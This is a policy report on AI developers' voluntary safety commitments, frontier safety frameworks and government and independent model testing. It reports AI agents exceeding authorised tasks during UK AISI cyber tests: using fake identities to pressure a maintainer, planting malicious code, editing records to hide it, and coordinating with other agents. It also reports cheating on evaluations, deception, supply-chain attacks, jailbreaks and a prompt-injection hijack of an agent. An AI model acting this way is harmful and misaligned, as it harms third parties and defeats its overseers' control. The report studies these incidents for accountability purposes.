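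These scores measure disclosure. A company may guard its model weights well and have good reason not to explain how, and most of the commitments never required it to publish anything. Companies could also earn points for formalities such as belonging to a US government consortium on AI safety. Every company got that point, although Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared any information about risks there. The commitment to publish test reports is different, because a company that owed a report and did not publish it broke its promise, whatever it did in private. Eleven of the 16 companies had published no safety evaluations.

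The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the companies did anything because they had promised to.

### Reviews of the safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories had promised. Twelve companies had published one, but six signatories had not, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. The reviewers scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

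This is a severe standard for a young industry, and the reviewers call it aspirational. But they also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing framework on each criterion. Most companies were therefore well short of what their rivals had already put in writing.

None of the twelve companies reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Several measured their risks relative to those of competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without anyone breaking a rule. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

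A good framework is weak evidence of good conduct. When reviewers from SaferAI rated companies' frameworks, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do, Meta scored only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework that its reviewers ranked third, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In risk assessment, the category that includes testing, three companies got a C+ and four got an F. The experts ranked OpenAI first in that category for the breadth of its tests and its work with outside testers. They found that the leading companies'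 frameworks had become more complete but sometimes still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework more than a year after the deadline.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, and that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a few firms deciding in private what is safe. Mistral's point about transparency is fair, but it doesn't explain why the company has not published the framework it promised.

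Four companies, including DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, so some of the low grades may reflect missing answers more than neglect of safety. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results. If so, outsiders cannot judge those tests.

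### Late and missing test reports

It is easier to judge a promise about a particular launch, because the report either appears with the model or it doesn't.

Developers were also slow to give government testers access. Four major developers agreed at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given UK AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

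In early 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long searches and writes up the results, and published the tool's safety report weeks later. Google then released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. It told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming", but nothing had appeared a week later. That August, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had checked the model. The company did not make clear whether they had checked it before the public could use it.

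In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. It had signed the Seoul commitments, but not the 2023 ones. When Fortune (2025) asked whether a safety report existed or would be published, xAI did not respond.

Google's answer is consistent with thorough private testing. A report that comes a month late still informs researchers, but it is too late for anyone who might have objected to the release. These companies chose to launch even though a short delay would have lost them little more than a few weeks' lead.

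Companies have also disputed what their own frameworks require. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases collected by the Midas Project, a group that tracks such policies.

- xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing this rule, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. It said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
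- OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as highly capable at hacking. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
- Google upgraded the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 the same month, and its score on a difficult reasoning test rose to 84.6%, from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material improvement. The company first said that its earlier evaluations still applied, then that it had done additional ones.

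Some of these readings may be sincere. OpenAI's framework could well have been badly drafted, although two outside commentators thought its meaning was plain. But in each case the company interpreted the rule in a way that let it release the model, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it.

A company can publish a safety report on time and still disclose less than it did before. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a review of Anthropic's safety report on two of its 2026 models. The reviewers thought the report made its claims sound easier to verify than they were. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, which matter because a model can score well on a test if its training data included the answers. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed similar declines.

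### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026 it issued version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules that would bind everyone. And the tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A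 long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the commercial reason more bluntly in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism. He said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave as another reason that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But engineers at Daihatsu falsified crash tests under comparable pressure, so the concern is realistic. The reliability of a promise to stop after a bad result depends on how independent the people judging the result are.

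Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Review of the reports by outside experts is required only in certain circumstances.

The replies differed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They point out that the pledge had always been weaker than it looked, because a footnote in the earlier policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what it will do. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks,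 and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing any laboratory's safety commitments. The criticism is largely justified, because Anthropic let people believe for more than two years that the pledge was firm. It is less clear whether the company also broke its Seoul promise. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did, but it also commits them not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are intolerable. It does not specify who decides which provision applies when the two conflict.

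The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July 2026. An auditor checking a company against its promises therefore has to establish first which version applied on the day of a release.

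### What the promises changed

The promises probably raised the minimum standard. In the summer of 2023 no developer had a published safety framework, and by 2025 twelve did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of Anthropic's, before the Seoul summit, so a government request can't fully explain the change. It probably had more influence on later frameworks, such as xAI's. xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell, and a fuller version six months later. California, New York and the European Union have since written the practice into their rules, as Zhang and colleagues describe, so a large developer covered by those rules can no longer simply abandon its framework.

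Working habits have changed too, though the evidence is less direct. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, most based on interviews with people who build AI systems. It found that work on safety, fairness and privacy had become more professional and routine, but that staff often still lacked training and support from their employers. Few of these studies would show whether anyone had delayed a powerful model because of a test.

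The opposing view is that companies keep their promises when doing so requires little sacrifice. The 2023 scores seem to support this, since every company described its model's abilities but few documented expensive security measures. Those scores are inconclusive, though, because companies also have the best reason to keep quiet about security. Better evidence comes from cases in which keeping a promise would have delayed a release, where companies launched first and reported later, or concluded that the rule did not apply. Four of the leading developers weakened their promises to pause when a pause began to look like a real possibility.

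The strongest counterexample is a set of safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 because its policy required them for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The company had to develop new filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and says it did so because of the policy. Anthropic says it managed this "at reasonable costs", but doubts that the same will hold for the safeguards that more capable models need.

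The two views are therefore fairly compatible. The promises got companies to write rules, run more tests and add some safeguards, roughly until keeping the promises would have meant falling behind a rival. A law could get companies to do more by binding their rivals too, but only if its requirements are strong enough. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher judges this framework much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

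## What government and outside testers have found in AI models

Audits of company promises mostly measure what the companies chose to publish. Government bodies and nonprofits have also tested the models directly. Their reports show what access the testers got, what they found and sometimes what the developer did next.

### How a test by agreement works

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. After a hacking test went wrong in July 2026, the institute described its procedure in some detail in its *Incident Report*.

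The developer provides the model and lets the testers switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public version. The testers then set up an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through many steps by itself, on a computer isolated from the institute's other systems. They give the agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data in a cyber range (an imitation of a company's network). They repeat the exercise many times because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. The July test used seven models, two ranges and 122 runs. Staff then review the records of what each agent did, partly with software, and the institute publishes its findings.

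With the filters off, the test measures the most a model could do for someone who had stolen it or found a way around its safeguards. To find out what an ordinary user could get from the public version, testers have to attack the filters. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

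Even a test run in good faith can understate a model's ability. UK AISI found that agents solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing power, so a developer that supplies little computing power, or a tester with a small budget, will get a more reassuring result. A test can also overstate ability if an agent finds the answer by a shortcut, because it hasn't shown that it can break into a system. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations.

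### A network with no planted weakness

UK AISI's earlier cyber ranges each contained a weak path for the model to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a 32-step simulated attack. AISI reported that the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and 22 steps on average.

The institute then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which had no planted weakness. It built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design. The aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit a route into such a network by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

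Two OpenAI models passed the UK's hardest cyber test at the first attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

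Although twelve runs is a small sample, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of them, so its true success rate is probably above 78%. At that rate, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. How well the result carries over to a real company is less certain. According to the institute's blog post on the test, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than they should have had.

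Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, had seen a similar jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 17% to 39% on hard challenges and from 14% to 63% on easy ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability gave the test a rough threshold. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. UK AISI said its results supported a Critical rating for both models.

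OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating itself when it launched the model around 18 November. UK AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, so OpenAI could have used the results, but the launch followed within about a week and the institute did not publish its findings until 1 December. OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards and security before releasing GPT-6 Astra, but it said it did so because its own preliminary evaluations could not rule out a Critical level. The UK AISI test confirmed OpenAI's judgment, and there is no sign that it changed the release.

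It also made the range less useful as a test. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. Testers can use a range that every new model completes to compare those models only by speed and cost.

### Flaws that developers repaired

Government testers have had their clearest practical effect on specific flaws. In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI studied how the system was built and later attacked the released version.

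OpenAI described the result that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI had found two new security weaknesses. An attacker who combined them with text written to hijack the agent could take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

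UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around them. Anthropic said that month that one universal jailbreak found by the government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards, because patching that single attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

These tests were real and led to repairs. Both companies let the testers see more than a customer could, and a working attack is hard to dispute. But security flaws are also the easiest kind of finding for a company to act on. OpenAI wanted a product that strangers could not hijack, and the repair took a day. Most of the public detail comes from the companies, which had reason to describe the cooperation as a success. The repairs also did not resolve the problem for long, since UK AISI published its automated jailbreaking technique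 only five months later.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help to build their successors, a company's models could move from one dangerous level of ability to the next before anyone outside the company had tested the first.

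Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

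Part of the estimate came from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

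The benchmarks alone therefore cannot establish that Anthropic had doubled its pace, and most of the other evidence is hidden. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where a removal mattered. Readers who doubt those conclusions still cannot check them, and Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged this drawback of the redactions.

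Even so, the assessment included information missing from Anthropic's public report. In that report, issued in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, which METR also read, the company called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

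The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Both documents appeared on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have hastened that statement, but the company did not give it as the reason.

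METR had also criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded survey of how people used the model. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later. METR's criticism is some evidence of its independence, since an evaluator that feared losing access would have been less critical.

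### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

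On the day of the Reuters story, UK AISI published a test that had found related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, another model of the same family. In simulations, Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI may have known about this result when it made its decision, but the reports mention only the company's own tests.

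The shelving is good evidence that a failed test can keep a finished model off the market, even when its launch was already planned. But OpenAI applied its own standard to its own results, and no government is reported to have asked it to stop, so the case offers little support for administrative guidance. The company also had other reasons to be careful that month. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing down part of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

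About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can judge whether the new model still had the problem only if they can compare both models' results with the same pass mark.

### Agents that attacked real people during tests

Some of the incidents behind that slowdown happened during safety testing. UK AISI's was the best documented. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. One of the agents had been trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

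The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Agents had also sent malicious files to real people. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates do not reliably indicate how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents reused its accounts, so the runs were not independent.

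UK AISI accepted part of the blame. It had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, had not told them what they must not do there, and had no live monitoring of the test. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also went beyond the task's limits in runs with sound instructions. The institute had accepted the risk of an open connection with weaker models and said it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

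The unauthorised activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of discovering it. Cyber Daily dates the public disclosure to 4 August, a week after the discovery, and Pinsent Masons notes that the institute also issued a 35-page technical report. Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, which hosted the code, and worked with the company to notify the users involved.

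By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of their own. In OpenAI's case, an agent under test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco) reports that the same agent reached four other public services during that test. METR later published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. UK AISI's incident involved both companies' models, and UK AISI had no motive to advertise how powerful they were. This makes it less likely that the companies' disclosures were a publicity stunt, a possibility some commentators raised.

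METR also searched its own tests and said at the end of August that a first scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

This openness is encouraging, because a tester that hid its own failures could hardly demand candour from developers. In response to the incidents, UK AISI is restricting internet access in its ranges and adding live monitoring, which makes tests safer but may also make them less like a real attack. Developers who lend a government a model with its filters off will also want to know how the government plans to contain it.

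### What the testers could not see

UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. That was enough time to run an automated test many times in parallel, but not to investigate an unexpected result. On 23 October, nearly three months after Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project, the institute published its analysis of why the model had done so.

Pre-release testing also misses models that a company uses internally and never releases, which may already be helping to build their successors. Four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) did open some of their internal models to METR for a joint study, and METR could also read the models' step-by-step reasoning, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In the later Anthropic assessment, however, METR worked from records and interviews. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, and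 Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

The terms on which METR may publish have changed quickly:

- For the joint study, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what non-public evidence appeared.
- For a review published on 20 October 2026, Anthropic could veto the whole text. It removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, stated. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report.
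- For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on it.

METR saw far more under the last arrangement, but the public saw a smaller share of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some details could help malicious people or are commercially sensitive, so trusted evaluators should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Sensitive information can also leak from testers. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in March 2026 and probed METR's systems in May, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

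Cotra goes further, objecting that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might undermine human control. If an evaluator reports a conclusion without the evidence, readers must trust an unproven method as well as the evaluator. This is a strong argument for disclosing evidence about risks of this kind, but it applies less to a hacking test, where the result is simply whether the agent gets into the network.

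The models themselves make testing harder. Despite UK AISI's precautions, one agent in its test environment worked out the names of the institute and a staff member. A model that can tell who is testing it may behave differently. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor because they increasingly solve difficult problems without showing their reasoning.

Testing reaches more models than the voluntary agreements cover, because anyone can test a model whose weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. But such tests come only after release. UK AISI estimated in 2026 that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model could complete Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027, and its users could remove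 any safeguards.

### The cases against the six conditions

| Condition | UK AISI and GPT-6.2 Astra | CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | METR and Anthropic | OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access and time | Mostly: filters off, but only four days | Yes: early access, then attacks on the released product | Mostly: eleven weeks with internal data, but no direct testing | Yes, as the company's own staff |
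| 2. Independence | Yes | Yes | Yes in its methods and conclusions, though Anthropic controlled the published evidence | No |
| 3. The model can fail | Yes, by OpenAI's definition of "Critical" | Partly: each attack works or fails, but there was no overall pass mark | Partly: the threshold exists, but the evidence was ambiguous | Yes, by the company's own standard |
| 4. Failing changes what happens | No visible effect on the launch | Yes, a repair within one business day | Unclear | Yes, OpenAI cancelled the release |
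| 5. Outside checking | Yes, but about two weeks after launch | Partly: most details come from OpenAI | Partly: conclusions without most of the key evidence | Very little |
| 6. Coverage | One developer | One product | One developer | One model |

Both government tests were real measurements. Public employees got access that customers do not have and made important findings. Neither test delayed a release, and CAISI ran its attacks after the product was on sale. OpenAI's own staff produced the only result in the table that kept a model off the market.

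Governments may also deserve only limited credit for this access. METR has no public authority, yet Anthropic gave it access to internal records on 12 August, almost seven weeks before the company signed the September accord at the White House, with its pledge to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable, and outside approval helps any company that sells to cautious customers. The British and American testers probably gained access partly for the same reasons and partly because they offered skilled help for free.

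## The United States' voluntary testing arrangements of 2026

CAISI, whose testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, cannot order a developer to hand over a model. Like UK AISI, it works through agreements with developers. In addition to these agreements, the Trump administration made requests of developers during 2026, nearly all without legal force. It also showed twice that it could act against a developer by other means.

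### The agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models. On 5 May 2026 its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

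CAISI may test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies could take part, in classified facilities if necessary.

This access is good, but it is only one of the six conditions for real testing. NIST mentions no result that would count as a failure, and it expects the tests to lead to "voluntary product improvements". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

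CAISI is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the executive order

In April, Anthropic gave selected partners its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about cybersecurity. LeoDex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review* traces the June order to this alarm.

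The White House reportedly also opposed letting more companies use Mythos Preview, because it feared hacking and worried that extra demand would interfere with the government's own use of the model. This is weak evidence, since it comes from Claw Times, which cited The Verge's account of a Wall Street Journal report. If the report is right, officials were already influencing who could use a model, partly for reasons unrelated to safety.

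Trump nearly signed a much stricter order. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft required a 90-day review before release and gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing ceremony over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified benchmark of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets that threshold after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

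The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- choose, together with the government, which partners get the model early.

The order adds that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

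Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the framework. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the developer may change the model in between. A model that crosses the threshold enters the scheme, but the order attaches no consequences to what the testers find. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that deceived its own developer, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

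The Congressional Research Service also noted that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It added that the government would be collecting sensitive details about powerful models in one place, which hackers might target.

### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its more capable model Mythos 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The reason Lutnick gave in the letter, according to Reuters, was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might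 use the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts reports that another American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards.

Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the export controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic thought there had been a "misunderstanding". It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

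On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Four days later the department dropped the licence requirement altogether, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

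While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI, which had been showing the model to officials for a month, agreed and opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. Officials approved customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* described their criteria as unclear.

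The wider release followed on 9 July. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, cites a report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives.

OpenAI's delay is the best American evidence that a request can change what a developer does. The company had a finished model it wanted to sell, and it held back the general release for about two weeks because officials asked. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But two weeks earlier Lutnick had shown what could happen to a company that launched a model the government was worried about, and OpenAI's executives almost certainly noticed. They may also have wanted a say in the new framework. The company called the preview a "short-term step" towards a repeatable process for later models.

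The delay is weaker evidence of real testing. Officials had the model for longer than UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, but the public did not learn what the officials tested or what result would have stopped the launch.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

A White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the beginning of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a way to measure what frontier models can do in a cyberattack before their wider release. In September CBS News reported that the government had still not published the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell which developers had joined, how long the tests lasted or what the government asked for.

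By then AI agents had broken into real systems during tests at several organisations, and the administration turned to the companies. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the September accord). Duball summarises its four points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to have outsiders assess them and to have an independent committee of the board review their progress.

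Duball names the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House's December list has SpaceX in place of xAI, but this is the same signatory, because SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is on neither list.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters the accord was "a start".

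In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took charge of the accord. Its four leaders told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. They warned that late reports and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", but did not specify any consequences. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes the order to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force met formally for the first time that week and discussed no new laws or rules.

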